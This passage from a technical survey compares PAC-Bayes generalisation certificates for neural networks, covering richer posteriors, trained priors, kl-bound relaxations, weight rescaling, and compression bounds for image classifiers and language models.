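Finding the eigenvectors directly would take too much computation, so Wu and colleagues approximate the curvature of each layer by a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For a layer with 784 inputs and 600 units, they then need the eigenvectors of a 784 by 784 matrix and a 600 by 600 matrix, instead of those of a matrix with 470,400 rows. The approximation worked reasonably well for the directions of greatest curvature. An inaccurate approximation would loosen the certificate but not invalidate it.

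They otherwise followed Dziugaite and Roy's procedure, with a few changes to the settings. For a network with one layer of 600 units on two-class MNIST, the factorised Gaussian gave a certificate of 15.4%. Rotating the axes once, at the trained weights, lowered it to 14.6%, and updating them during training lowered it to 12.0%. On random labels, the version with axes updated during training gave 56.8%, correctly above the true error of 50%.

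### Kronecker flows

Huang, Touati and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Neural Network with Kronecker Flow*, learn the correlations during training instead of deriving them from the curvature. They write the weight matrix of a layer as

W = M + A(S ∘ E)B

M holds the means, and E is a matrix of independent standard Gaussian noise. The symbol ∘ means entrywise multiplication, so S scales each entry of E separately. A then mixes the rows and B mixes the columns. Huang and colleagues make A and B triangular with ones on the diagonal, so det Σ is the product of the squared entries of S. The distribution is still Gaussian, and its KL divergence can still be computed exactly. For a layer with 784 inputs and 600 units, A and B together have about 487,000 free entries, while a full covariance matrix would have 110 billion.

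Without the separate scales in S, and with diagonal A and B, the variance of each weight is a row factor times a column factor, which is more restrictive than a factorised Gaussian. On LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, this version raised the certificate from 10.8% to 13.0%.

Huang and colleagues also replace A and B with invertible neural networks, a construction called a normalising flow, which makes the posterior non-Gaussian. The density of a sampled weight matrix is the density of the original noise divided by the factor by which the flow stretches volume at that point. One can therefore compute ln(Q(w)/P(w)) for every sample, which is impossible for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The average over independent samples is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence, but it can still be too low by chance.

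The table shows certificates on MNIST. Each row compares two posteriors trained with the same kind of objective.

| Posterior | Hidden layers | Classes | Factorised | Richer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated, Wu and colleagues | 600 | 2 | 15.4% | 12.0% | exact |
| Rotated | 600, 600 | 2 | 19.2% | 14.6% | exact |
| Rotated | 600 | 10 | 28.7% | 21.3% | exact |
| Rotated | 200, 200 | 10 | 41.7% | 21.5% | exact |
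| Linear, Huang and colleagues | 600 | 10 | 23.8% | 21.7% | exact |
| Linear | 600, 600 | 10 | 25.9% | 25.3% | exact |
| Linear | LeNet-5 | 10 | 10.8% | 10.1% | exact |
| Nonlinear, Huang and colleagues | 600 | 10 | 24.1% | 20.4% | estimated |
| Nonlinear | 600, 600 | 10 | 26.4% | 22.5% | estimated |
| Nonlinear | LeNet-5 | 10 | 10.8% | 10.0% | estimated |

The two groups' certificates for factorised Gaussians differ by almost as much as the richer posteriors gain. For one hidden layer of 600 units and ten classes, Wu and colleagues report 28.7% and Huang and colleagues 23.8%. Compared with the lower figure, the rotated Gaussian lowers the certificate by 2.5 points instead of 7.4. The drop from 41.7% to 21.5% is also suspect, because Huang and colleagues certified a larger network on the same task at 25.9% with a factorised Gaussian. Differences in tuning probably explain much of the discrepancy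 between the groups' results.

The choice of network affected the certificate more than the choice of posterior did. With a factorised Gaussian, moving from the one-layer network to LeNet-5 lowered the certificate by 13 points, while replacing the Gaussian with the nonlinear flow lowered it by at most 3.9 points on any network.

The nonlinear certificates are not strictly valid, because they appear to treat the estimated KL divergence as exact. For the one-layer network, the published bound is half a point above the kl bound calculated from that estimate. The gap is the same for the factorised Gaussian, whose KL divergence is exact, so the published bound seems to include no allowance for error in the estimate.

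Huang and colleagues prove a theorem that could supply an allowance for sampling error, for flows that stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. As printed, it limits overestimates. A certificate needs a limit on underestimates, but a similar limit exists for those. The larger problem is the theorem's constants. For the one-layer network, which has about 477,000 parameters, and a flow that leaves distances unchanged, the allowance with 10,000 samples is about 21,000 nats at 99% confidence, while the estimated KL divergence is only 4,725 nats. The sampling error itself is probably tiny, since in this example the quantity being averaged varies by about 490 nats between samples, and the mean of 10,000 would typically be off by about five. A sharper theorem might therefore turn these figures into certificates with only a small allowance.

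### Weight correlation and low-rank posteriors

Adding correlations can also make a bound worse. In *How does Weight Correlation Affect the Generalisation Ability of Deep Neural Networks?*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2020) measure the average cosine similarity between the weight vectors of neurons in the same layer after training. They use this average, ρ, as the correlation between those neurons' weights in the posterior. The variances stay fixed and the weights are independent under the prior, so the KL divergence can only rise with ρ.

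For a layer with 784 inputs, 600 units and ρ = 0.3, a typical value in their fully connected networks, the Gaussian formula gives a KL increase of about 82,000 nats. (The published formula gives twice that, because it omits a factor of one half.) With 60,000 examples, this increase alone would put the certificate above 74%, even with no training errors. There is no reason to expect this correlation to help, because the cosine similarity describes the trained weights and doesn't show the directions in which noise is harmless.

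Jin and colleagues use the KL divergence to rank networks by how much worse they do on new data than on the training data, but they report no certificates. For nine networks trained on CIFAR-10, the score ordered 29 of the 36 pairs correctly when it included correlations and 24 when it did not. Penalising ρ during training also slightly lowered the test error of several networks. These results suggest that ρ helps to predict performance, but they are not evidence about the tightness of a bound.

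*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) instead reduces the number of random quantities. It writes each weight matrix as W = ABᵀ, where A and B each have r columns, and puts a factorised Gaussian on the entries of A and B. With r = 10, a layer with 784 inputs and 600 units has 13,840 random entries instead of 470,400. Entries of W that share a row of A or B become dependent.

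Every possible matrix has rank at most r, so together these matrices have zero volume in the full weight space. The KL divergence from an ordinary Gaussian prior on W is therefore infinite. Toure and Stephens avoid this by putting the prior, like the posterior, on A and B and measuring the divergence there. The complexity term of their PAC-Bayes bound scales with the square root of the number of entries in A and B, rather than the number in W. For the layer above, that square root is about six times smaller, but a scaling result does not show how large an actual certificate would be.

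The prior on each entry of A and B is a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, so the KL divergence has to be estimated by sampling. With an ordinary Gaussian prior, it could be computed exactly. The low-rank form also has the same drawback as a linear network: A and B can vary in r² independent directions without changing their product, and a factorised Gaussian cannot align with those directions.

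### Bounding a sampler's error without its KL divergence

For a sampled posterior, one can try to avoid the KL divergence. The usual PAC-Bayes proof averages over the prior, which does not depend on the data. In *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms* (2024), Maurer instead averages over the posterior and asks how much its density can change when one training example is replaced.

For the Gibbs posterior with a loss between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes nλ r(w) by at most λ. It also changes ln Z by at most λ, so the log density changes by at most 2λ. A standard inequality for functions that depend only slightly on each example, followed by Markov's inequality, then gives

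R(w) − r(w) ≤ λ + √(ln(1/δ)/2n)

where R(w) is the true risk of the network with weights w. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and a single draw of w. The user can therefore keep one sampled network instead of drawing new weights for every prediction. Maurer's general theorem covers any density proportional to the prior times exp(H), provided that replacing one example changes H by at most a known amount. In physics H is called a Hamiltonian, hence the paper's title.

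The bound is vacuous at λ = 1, the setting in Ujváry and colleagues' experiments, but it can be informative at smaller values. Maurer and colleagues used Langevin Monte Carlo to train networks on 8,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. At λ = 0.125, the training error was about 10%. If the networks were exact samples from the Gibbs posterior, the bound would be about 24% at δ = 0.05, compared with 50% for guessing.

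The formula assumes exact sampling, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. It also applies equally to random labels, as Maurer and colleagues point out, so it cannot be useful once λ is large enough for the network to fit random labels.

Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, remove the need for convergence. Consider a random process that starts from the prior P and has the Gibbs posterior G as a stationary distribution, meaning that weights drawn from G would still follow G after any number of steps. Let Q_t be the distribution of the weights at time t. By a general form of the second law of thermodynamics, KL(Q_t‖G) never increases, so it is at most KL(P‖G). Writing out both divergences gives

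KL(Q_t‖P) + nλ r(Q_t) + ln Z ≤ nλ r(P) + ln Z

The unknown ln Z cancels, leaving

KL(Q_t‖P) ≤ nλ [ r(P) − r(Q_t) ]

This is an upper bound on the KL divergence, as a certificate requires. It holds at any time, even if the process has not come close to G. The number of weights does not appear in the bound.

Harel and colleagues apply the inequality mainly to Langevin dynamics in continuous time, with a penalty on large weights that matches the prior. They also drop the term r(Q_t), which lets them calculate the allowance before training. At λ = 0.1, with an initial loss of 0.69, the true error then exceeds the training error by at most about 19 points. They obtain nonvacuous bounds on a few small two-class problems, including versions of MNIST and SVHN, but describe these bounds as not very tight.

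A computer has to take finite steps, which changes the stationary distribution. An accept-or-reject step corrects for this, so the inequality also holds for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo if every chain starts from the prior. For the ten-digit MNIST network at λ = 1, the sampled networks had an average bounded cross-entropy of about 0.023 and a training error of 6.5%. An untrained network has a loss of about 0.25 or more, so the inequality's upper bound on the KL divergence is at least 0.227 nats per image, about ten times the estimate from thermodynamic integration. The resulting certificate would be 35% at best, compared with 19.9% for the factorised Gaussian. Measuring the training error rigorously would also require many independent chains.

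Maurer and colleagues lose less by keeping the whole curve of training loss against temperature. On the ten-digit task, they report a bound of 24.7% for a fully connected network, compared with 31.6% for Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' best factorised certificate. For a convolutional network, their bound is 20.3%, compared with 21.7%. But these bounds depend on the random-label calibration, which multiplies the estimated KL divergence by a correction factor. In the two-class experiments with 8,000 images, the factor was 0.77 for MNIST and 0.89 for CIFAR-10. A factor below one lowers the estimate, so if the calibration assumption is wrong, the result may not bound the true risk. Maurer and colleagues estimate that a rigorous version would need step sizes of around one ten-millionth even for their smallest network.

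## How much slack comes from the prior, the inequality and the training?

The Gaussian restriction loosens the certificate by about 3 to 5 percentage points on small MNIST networks, after adjusting for the errors that one can estimate. A data-free prior loosens it much more. On the same dataset, training the prior on half of the images removed 16 to 22 points of slack, measured as the certificate minus the test error. The formula, the training objective and the number of weight samples can each add from a fraction of a point to more than ten points, but a careful user can avoid most of that.

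### Priors centred on random weights

Dziugaite and Roy centred their prior on the network's random starting weights. Their six networks trained on true labels had certificates between 16.1% and 22.3%, while the test errors of the randomised classifiers were between 3.2% and 3.5%. Almost all of the difference comes from the KL divergence. For the network with one layer of 600 units, removing the KL divergence from the bound would lower the certificate from 16.1% to about 3.3%.

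The divergence is large because random weights contain no information about digits, so training has to move them a long way relative to the prior's standard deviation. Tuning that standard deviation doesn't make the divergence small. Dziugaite and Roy chose the prior's variance after seeing the data, picking from an infinite list of values, each about 1% smaller than the last, and splitting δ among them. Choosing the variance this way adds about 12 nats, or 0.02 points, to the bound.

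### Priors trained on part of the data

The prior may depend on data, but not on the examples used to compute the empirical risk. We can therefore split the data into two parts, train an ordinary network on the first, and centre the prior on the trained weights. Training of the posterior starts from this prior and can use all the data. The kl bound keeps its form, but n and the empirical risk now refer only to the second part, as *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) sets out.

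Using half of the examples to learn the prior doubles the weight of each nat of KL divergence in the bound. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) shows that, for bounds linear in the KL divergence, a data-dependent prior can still give a tighter bound on average than the best data-free prior, which is the one that minimises the average KL divergence over training sets. It does so if the reduction in KL divergence per remaining example outweighs the loss from measuring the risk on fewer examples.

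Researchers first applied the idea to support vector machines and only later to deep learning. In 2018 Dziugaite and Roy tried a variant for neural networks. They trained the prior on all of the data, but added enough noise that no single example had much influence. Their tightest certificate on ten-digit MNIST was 21%, for a network with a test error of 12%.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues then got much tighter certificates with a simple data split. They trained the prior's mean on 30,000 MNIST images. They used dropout, which switches off random units during training, because the prior overfitted without it. The table gives their results for one training objective on a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units and a small convolutional network.

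| Network | Prior | Certificate | Test error | KL divergence per image | Test error at the prior's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | random | 31.55% | 9.21% | 0.1383 | 87.92% |
| Fully connected | trained | 2.79% | 2.02% | 0.0010 | 2.02% |
| Convolutional | random | 21.65% | 5.13% | 0.1039 | 94.78% |
| Convolutional | trained | 1.55% | 1.04% | 0.0001 | 1.04% |

With a trained prior, the gap between the certificate and the test error falls from 22.3 points to 0.8 for the fully connected network and from 16.5 points to 0.5 for the convolutional network. A better posterior can therefore tighten the certificate very little once the prior is trained. The convolutional network's certificate is under 2%, so replacing its factorised Gaussian with the Gibbs posterior could lower it by less than 2 points.

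The published certificates for trained priors are probably slightly too low. With 30,000 images left for the bound, the logarithmic term would raise the convolutional network's certificate to 1.57% even if the KL divergence were zero. The published 1.55% fits the formula only if n, the number of images used in the bound, is about 60,000, the size of the whole training set. The same is true of the fully connected network's 2.79%. If the same n also divided the KL divergence, the correct certificates are about 1.7% and 3.2%. This hardly affects the comparison with random priors.

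### Whether the posterior still learns anything

The last column of the table supports the main objection to trained priors. The prior's mean already has the same test error as the final randomised classifier, so on MNIST the second stage of training achieved almost nothing. If the posterior equals the prior, the KL divergence is zero and the certificate is a test-set bound on the prior, with a larger logarithmic term than necessary. García-Pérez and colleagues exclude trained priors from their study for this reason. They argue that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, the method amounts to a more complicated train-test split.

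The CIFAR-10 results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues partly support this. Their best certificate was 16.7%, for a network with 15 layers and about 13 million parameters. Calculated with the 15,000 images left for the bound, it should probably be about 17.6%. The test error was 14.9% for the prior's mean and 14.8% for the posterior.

The posterior can learn more when the prior is weaker. With a 9-layer network and a prior trained on half of the images, the prior's mean had a test error of 25.2%. One training objective produced a posterior with a test error of 23.1% and a certificate of 37.3%. Another kept the posterior close to the prior, which gave a test error of 25.4% and a certificate of 29.0%. A user who picks the smallest certificate therefore gets a posterior that is no more accurate than the prior's mean.

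*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) also reports that an ordinary test-set bound was tighter than the PAC-Bayes certificate in 13 of the 14 published cases checked. It concludes that a bound with a trained prior can confirm that a network generalises but does not explain why.

### How much of the prior must lie on good networks

Picard-Weibel and colleagues also prove that no choice of posterior can make up for a bad prior. For most PAC-Bayes bounds, including the kl bound, the smallest value that any posterior can reach depends only on the distribution of empirical risks among networks drawn at random from the prior. For example, the lambda bound's minimum depends on the data only through Z. The number of weights and the architecture affect these minima only by changing the distribution of risks.

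This helps explain a result that puzzled Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the KL divergence was generally smaller for deeper networks, even though it sums over more weights. They suggested that each weight has to move less in a larger network. Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that the deeper networks also had better trained priors. When most networks drawn from the prior are already good, moving probability towards the best ones helps little, so the optimal posterior stays close to the prior.

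They then calculate how much of the prior's mass must lie on good networks. A certificate of 1.5% with 60,000 examples requires at least five parts in a trillion on networks with a training error below 1.65%. For comparison, they imagine a prior containing only perfect digit classifiers with their ten labels shuffled at random. One in 3.6 million of these has the right labels, which is more than enough. If the classifiers instead find 20 perfect clusters of images and label each at random, the share with the right labels is about two in 10²⁰, far below the threshold.

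That threshold comes from one of Catoni's bounds, which is much looser than the kl bound when there are few training errors. Suppose a share p of the prior's mass lies on networks with no training errors, and the posterior is the prior restricted to these networks. Its KL divergence is ln(1/p), and the kl bound gives a certificate of 1 − exp(−c). The certificate is 1.5% when ln(1/p) is about 900 nats, so p can be as small as one in 10³⁹⁰. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter bound would relax their requirement, but the kl bound relaxes it enormously, and the 20-cluster prior would pass easily. Guessing every label independently would still fail by a wide margin, since Picard-Weibel and colleagues put its chance of getting under 1.65% error on MNIST below one in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

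Their theorem concerns the best posterior of any shape. If the posterior must be a factorised Gaussian, the location of the good networks also matters, because a Gaussian cannot concentrate on good networks that are scattered across weight space. Training the prior helps here too, since it puts the Gaussian in a region where most networks are already good. Compression bounds avoid the problem differently, by using data-free priors that favour networks with short descriptions.

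### The kl bound and its relaxations

A computer can invert the kl bound in a fraction of a second, so the final certificate doesn't need a looser formula. Explicit formulas are still popular because they are easy to differentiate. Each replaces the kl divergence with a simpler lower bound. The classic bound uses Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)². The quadratic bound of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues uses the same refined inequality as the lambda bound, and it equals the lambda bound at the best λ.

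García-Pérez and colleagues derived two tighter formulas in October 2025. One adds a factor of 1 − r to the quadratic bound, where r is the empirical risk. The other removes one c from an older bound by Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin, where c is the right-hand side of the kl bound. The table applies all of these bounds to three cases. The first is the worked MNIST certificate, with r = 0.1236 and c = 0.01976. The second is typical of a trained prior, with r = 0.02 and c = 0.001. The third is close to the best CIFAR-10 result that García-Pérez and colleagues obtained with a data-free prior, with r = 0.587 and c = 0.051.

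| Bound | Formula | MNIST, random prior | Trained prior | CIFAR-10, random prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kl | numerical inversion | 19.9% | 2.69% | 73.5% |
| Quadratic with 1 − r | (√(r + a) + √a)², a = c(1 − r)/2 | 20.9% | 2.73% | 76.7% |
| Tightened Tolstikhin-Seldin | r + c + √(2rc) | 21.3% | 2.73% | 88.3% |
| Quadratic | (√(r + a) + √a)², a = c/2 | 21.6% | 2.74% | 88.8% |
| Classic | r + √(c/2) | 22.3% | 4.24% | 74.7% |
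| Tolstikhin-Seldin | r + 2c + √(2rc) | 23.3% | 2.83% | 93.4% |

No explicit formula is best at every error rate. As Dziugaite and Roy noted, the classic bound is poor at low error rates. Even when there are no training errors, its allowance shrinks only with √c, while the kl bound's shrinks with c. At high error rates, the classic bound is nearly as good as the kl bound, while most of the others are poor. The kl bound allows a gap of roughly √(2p(1 − p)c) between the empirical and true risk, where p is the error rate. The quadratic bound drops the factor 1 − p, which makes its allowance about three times too large at an error rate of 90%.

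For the worked MNIST certificate, then, a looser formula costs 1.0 to 3.4 points. Numerical inversion recovers all of it.

### Training on the wrong objective

A looser formula can still do harm when used as the training objective, because it changes the weight of the loss relative to the KL divergence, and therefore which posterior the optimiser finds. Differentiating the kl bound gives the correct ratio, but García-Pérez and colleagues show that the quadratic bound puts too much weight on the KL divergence.

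The surrogate loss distorts the ratio further. In MNIST runs by García-Pérez and colleagues, the error rate was roughly 3.5 times the bounded cross-entropy throughout training, so an objective that uses the two interchangeably gives accuracy too little weight by that factor. They correct for this by estimating the factor during training from moving averages of the two losses and multiplying the cross-entropy gradient by it.

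They tested this with data-free priors on the fully connected MNIST network that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had used. The last column shows the certificates after they also tuned a constant factor on the KL term by trial and error.

| Training objective | Plain cross-entropy | Corrected for the error rate | With a tuned KL factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic bound | 42.5% | 34.5% | 31.5% |
| Tightened Tolstikhin-Seldin | 33.5% | 32.9% | 31.5% |
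| kl bound, differentiated directly | 35.6% | 32.5% | 31.5% |

With plain cross-entropy, the tightened Tolstikhin-Seldin bound works better as a training objective than the kl bound, even though it is looser. The looser bound gives too little weight to the KL divergence, and this happens to offset part of the error from the surrogate loss. After the correction, the kl bound does slightly better.

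The three objectives agree in the last column because tuning one factor can produce any ratio. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reached 31.6% on this network with the quadratic bound, after searching over the prior's standard deviation and the optimiser's settings. The new methods therefore reduce the tuning needed, but on MNIST they have not clearly lowered the best certificate a factorised Gaussian can reach.

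The benefit of differentiating the kl bound directly is clearer on CIFAR-10. For a 5-layer network with 12,266 parameters, it gave a certificate of 75.6%, while training on either explicit formula left the posterior at the prior, with a certificate above 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The best certificate was 73.8%, for a 4-layer network with 9,946 parameters. A version with 315,722 parameters reached 75.8%, and the bounds were vacuous for larger networks.

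García-Pérez and colleagues describe these as the first nonvacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10. This can be true only for data-free priors, because Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had certified CIFAR-10 networks with trained priors five years earlier. The two sets of results also show how much the prior matters on this dataset. The error certificates are about 74% with random priors and 17% with trained ones, although the networks differ greatly in size.

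Ujváry and colleagues' Gaussian probably has the same mismatch. In the worked MNIST certificate, the error rate is about 2.9 times the bounded cross-entropy, and a change in the error rate affects the kl bound 0.56 times as much as an equal change in KL divergence per image. Multiplying the two gives a weight of about 1.6 for the cross-entropy, while the training objective used 1. A Gaussian trained with the larger weight should have a somewhat smaller certificate. This mismatch is separate from the poor optimisation that added at least 1.6 to 2.1 points to their full-data certificates.

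Too little weight on the KL divergence is also a problem, because it loosens the certificate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the fully connected network with the KL term multiplied by 0.1. The test error fell to 2.9%, compared with 9.2% under the quadratic bound, but the certificate rose from 31.6% to 55.2%. With a data-free prior, the network with the smallest certificate is therefore much less accurate than it could be.

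They also replaced the Gaussians with Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, and found no consistent difference. For the convolutional network, the best certificate rose from 21.7% to 24.3% with a random prior but stayed at 1.55% with a trained prior. The shape of the noise on each weight seems to matter little as long as the weights are independent.

### Rescaling a network without changing it

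If we multiply all of a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number a and divide its outgoing weights by a, the network computes the same function. But the KL divergence can change a great deal, because it compares weights rather than functions.

Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, illustrate this with a network that has one hidden unit and two weights. Let the prior for both weights be centred at zero with standard deviation σ. Let the posterior for each weight have a mean of σ and a standard deviation of σ. After rescaling by a, the KL divergence is

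a² + 1/a² − 1

This is 1 nat for a = 1 and 99 nats for a = 10, even though the randomised classifier makes the same predictions in both cases.

Since the kl bound holds for every posterior, a user may rescale the posterior after training and keep the version with the smallest KL divergence. Rescaling leaves the risks unchanged. Rouchouse and colleagues show that for a Gaussian prior centred at zero, exactly one set of scaling factors is best. Their algorithm finds it by adjusting one hidden unit at a time, using a formula for that unit's best factor given its neighbours' factors.

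Comparing distributions over functions instead of weights could in principle reduce the KL divergence further, because merging weight settings that give the same function never raises it. But a description of a ReLU network that doesn't change under rescaling requires the products of weights along each path from input to output. A product of Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, and different paths share weights, so the KL divergence between the distributions of these products has no usable formula. The KL divergence under the best fixed rescaling is an upper bound on it.

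Rouchouse and colleagues tested rescaling on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights, and on a CIFAR-10 network with about 5.2 million. It typically cut the KL divergence to a quarter and halved the bound, which made some vacuous bounds nonvacuous. The two reductions are consistent because their bound grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

These gains may not carry over to the certificates discussed above, because Rouchouse and colleagues did not train their posteriors to minimise the bound. For MNIST they put noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 around the trained weights and used a prior with a standard deviation of 1. That mismatch alone adds about 3.0 nats per weight to the KL divergence. A prior standard deviation of 0.1 would have cut this to about 0.75 nats, also a fourfold reduction. Rescaling the posterior is equivalent to giving the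 prior a different scale for each hidden unit, so part of the measured gain probably comes from correcting a badly chosen prior variance. On CIFAR-10 they tried many combinations of standard deviations, so this explanation is less complete there.

Their guarantee that there is a single best rescaling also requires a prior centred at zero, whereas Dziugaite and Roy, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, and García-Pérez and colleagues centred their priors on random or trained weights. Rescaling is still allowed with such a prior, but it moves the posterior's mean away from the prior's, so the saving is likely to be smaller.

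### Sampling the weights

Langford and Caruana's correction accounts for estimating the error from a finite number of weight samples. With δ′ = 0.01, it raises the worked MNIST certificate by about 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 sampled networks, 1.3 points for 10,000 and 0.3 points for 150,000. The studies above usually sample 150,000.

### The sources side by side

The table lists the slack from each of these sources alongside the slack from the Gaussian restriction. The amounts can't be added up, because they come from different networks and removing one source changes the slack from the others. For example, a trained prior shrinks the KL divergence so much that the posterior's shape and the training objective have little effect on the slack that remains.

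| Source of slack | Cost in points | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Random prior instead of a trained one | 16 to 22 | MNIST, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues |
| Training objective | up to 11 | MNIST, García-Pérez and colleagues, before and after tuning |
| Factorised Gaussian instead of the Gibbs posterior | about 3 to 5 | small MNIST networks, Ujváry and colleagues, adjusted |
| Incomplete optimisation of the Gaussian | at least 1.6 to 2.1 | the same networks |
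| Explicit formula instead of the kl bound | 1.0 to 3.4 | worked MNIST certificate |
| Finite number of sampled networks | 0.3 to 4.3 | the same certificate, 150,000 down to 1,000 samples |
| Logarithmic term | 0.04 | the same certificate |
| Ignoring rescaling | half of the bound | priors centred at zero and posteriors not trained on the bound; unknown for the certificates above |

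## Do certificates for large networks use Gaussian posteriors at all?

Most do not. Factorised Gaussians are common in certificates for small image classifiers, but nearly all certificates for large networks cover a single compressed network with fixed weights. Their complexity term is the length of the compressed file instead of a divergence between two Gaussians, so the Gaussian restriction does not loosen them. They are loose mainly because the file is longer than it needs to be and because compression makes the network less accurate.

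### The bound for one classifier

A code fixed before seeing the data can define a prior over networks that favours short descriptions. The code turns each network in some large set into a string of bits, and it must be prefix-free, so no string is the beginning of another. If the string for network h has length ℓ(h), a sequence of fair coin flips starts with that string with probability 2^(−ℓ(h)). The sequence can start with at most one network's string, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality) and can serve as the prior.

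For one fixed network, Chernoff's inequality limits the chance that the empirical risk r falls far below the true risk R. The chance that this happens with kl(r‖R) above ε is at most exp(−nε). Now allow each network a failure probability of δ times its prior probability, and solve for ε. The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every network whose empirical risk is below its true risk satisfies

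kl( r(h) ‖ R(h) ) ≤ [ ℓ(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ] / n

Each bit in the file adds 0.69 nats to the bound's complexity term. The kl bound gives the same result, with a slightly larger logarithmic term, if the posterior puts all its mass on h. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) derived it that way in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*. Nobody has to draw random weights, so the bound needs no correction for a finite number of draws. As with other PAC-Bayes bounds, the user can compress a network in many ways and keep the version with the smallest bound.

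For the MNIST network in the worked certificate, an ordinary file is far too long to give a non-vacuous bound. The network's 118,282 weights, stored at 32 bits each, would take 2.6 million nats, or 44 per training image.

### A certificate from a file of 0.38 kilobytes

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, get much shorter files by limiting what training can change. They write the weights as

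θ = θ₀ + Pw

where θ₀ is a random starting point and P is a random matrix. A computer can regenerate both from a seed fixed in advance, so the file only has to describe w. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, w has 1,000 entries. Lotfi and colleagues round each entry to one of seven learned values and store the result with arithmetic coding, which gives common values shorter codes.

The file is 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,110 bits (2,158 nats). Encoding the file's length to make the code prefix-free adds about 16 nats, and ln(1/δ) adds 3 for δ = 0.05. Dividing the total by 60,000 images gives 0.0363. The published certificate is 11.6%, which corresponds to a training error of about 4%. With no training errors, a file of the same size would give a certificate of 3.6%.

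The best data-free Gaussian certificate from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 21.7%, had a KL divergence of about 6,200 nats, and the compressed network needs a third as many. This is weak evidence about Gaussians, though, because one could also put a factorised Gaussian on the 1,000 entries of w. Much of the reduction may come from training in so few directions.

### Image classifiers up to ImageNet

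The first nonvacuous certificate for ImageNet did use Gaussians, and they helped. Zhou and colleagues pruned 67% of the weights of MobileNet, a small network, and rounded the rest. The compressed file took 452 kilobytes, and the network misclassified 35% of the 1.28 million training images. For that single network, the formula above gives an error bound of 98.3%, while random guessing among 1,000 classes has an error rate of 99.9%.

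They then added independent Gaussian noise to each remaining weight. The predictions hardly changed, so the file had specified the weights more precisely than necessary. Their prior is a mixture of Gaussians centred on the possible rounded values, and under it the noise saves 102 kilobytes. The remaining 350 kilobytes give the published certificate of 96.5%, compared with the pruned network's validation error of 40%. On MNIST, their certificate was 46%.

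Lotfi and colleagues gave up this saving to use arithmetic coding, which shortens the file by more than the saving would. The saving requires every weight to take the same number of bits, because otherwise the KL divergence no longer splits into a sum over weights, and arithmetic coding breaks that condition. A single network is also a restricted posterior with its own tightness gap, but nobody seems to have measured that gap for a large network.

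The table compares Lotfi and colleagues' certificates with the best earlier data-free ones, all of which used Gaussian noise. They computed the earlier figures for FashionMNIST and the two CIFAR datasets themselves, using the method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues.

| Dataset | Compressed size | Data-free prior | Earlier best, Gaussian | Data-dependent prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
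| FashionMNIST | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 46.5% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 89.9% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 100% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 46.3 KB | 93.5% | 96.5% | 40.9% |

The CIFAR-10 result came three years before the data-free certificates of García-Pérez and colleagues, so their claim to be first on that dataset can hold only for Gaussian posteriors. The best results in the last column used a zero-dimensional subspace, so they are essentially held-out tests of the prior.

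Compressing a network to a small size does not give a good certificate if its training error is high. Inverting the kl bound for the ImageNet size and certificate published by Lotfi and colleagues gives a training error of roughly 73%, against 35% for the network of Zhou and colleagues. Lotfi and colleagues thus improved the certificate by three points with a network that has about twice the training error. Zhou and colleagues had imagined a 30-kilobyte network with 10% training error and 30% test error. Its certificate would be about 32%, but nobody has come close to producing a network that small and accurate.

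*Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures, argues that if a bound is tight because the compressed network has high training error, it may reflect the compression scheme more than the original network. It also finds that the KL divergence barely changes as the training set grows, although a good measure should respond to the amount of data. Both objections concern using these bounds to explain why networks generalise, and neither affects the validity of a certificate for the compressed network.

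Starting from a network trained on other data helps more than a better code. When θ₀ came from ImageNet training instead of random numbers, the CIFAR-10 certificate fell from 58.2% to 35.1%. This starting point did not depend on any CIFAR-10 images, so the bound could still use all of them.

### The first bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The usual loss is again the cross-entropy, here measured in bits by taking logarithms in base 2. A loss of b bits is as bad as guessing among 2^b equally likely tokens. As with images, this loss must have an upper limit before a bound can apply.

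Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, impose one by prediction smoothing. They mix the model's predictions with a uniform distribution that has a small share α. No token in a vocabulary of V then gets a probability below α/V, and the loss varies over a range of at most

Δ = log₂( 1 + (1 − α)V/α )

With m independent examples, the bound becomes

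R(h) ≤ r(h) + Δ √( [ ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ] / 2m )

A larger α narrows the range but worsens the predictions, so they tune it and add the cost of describing it to the file.

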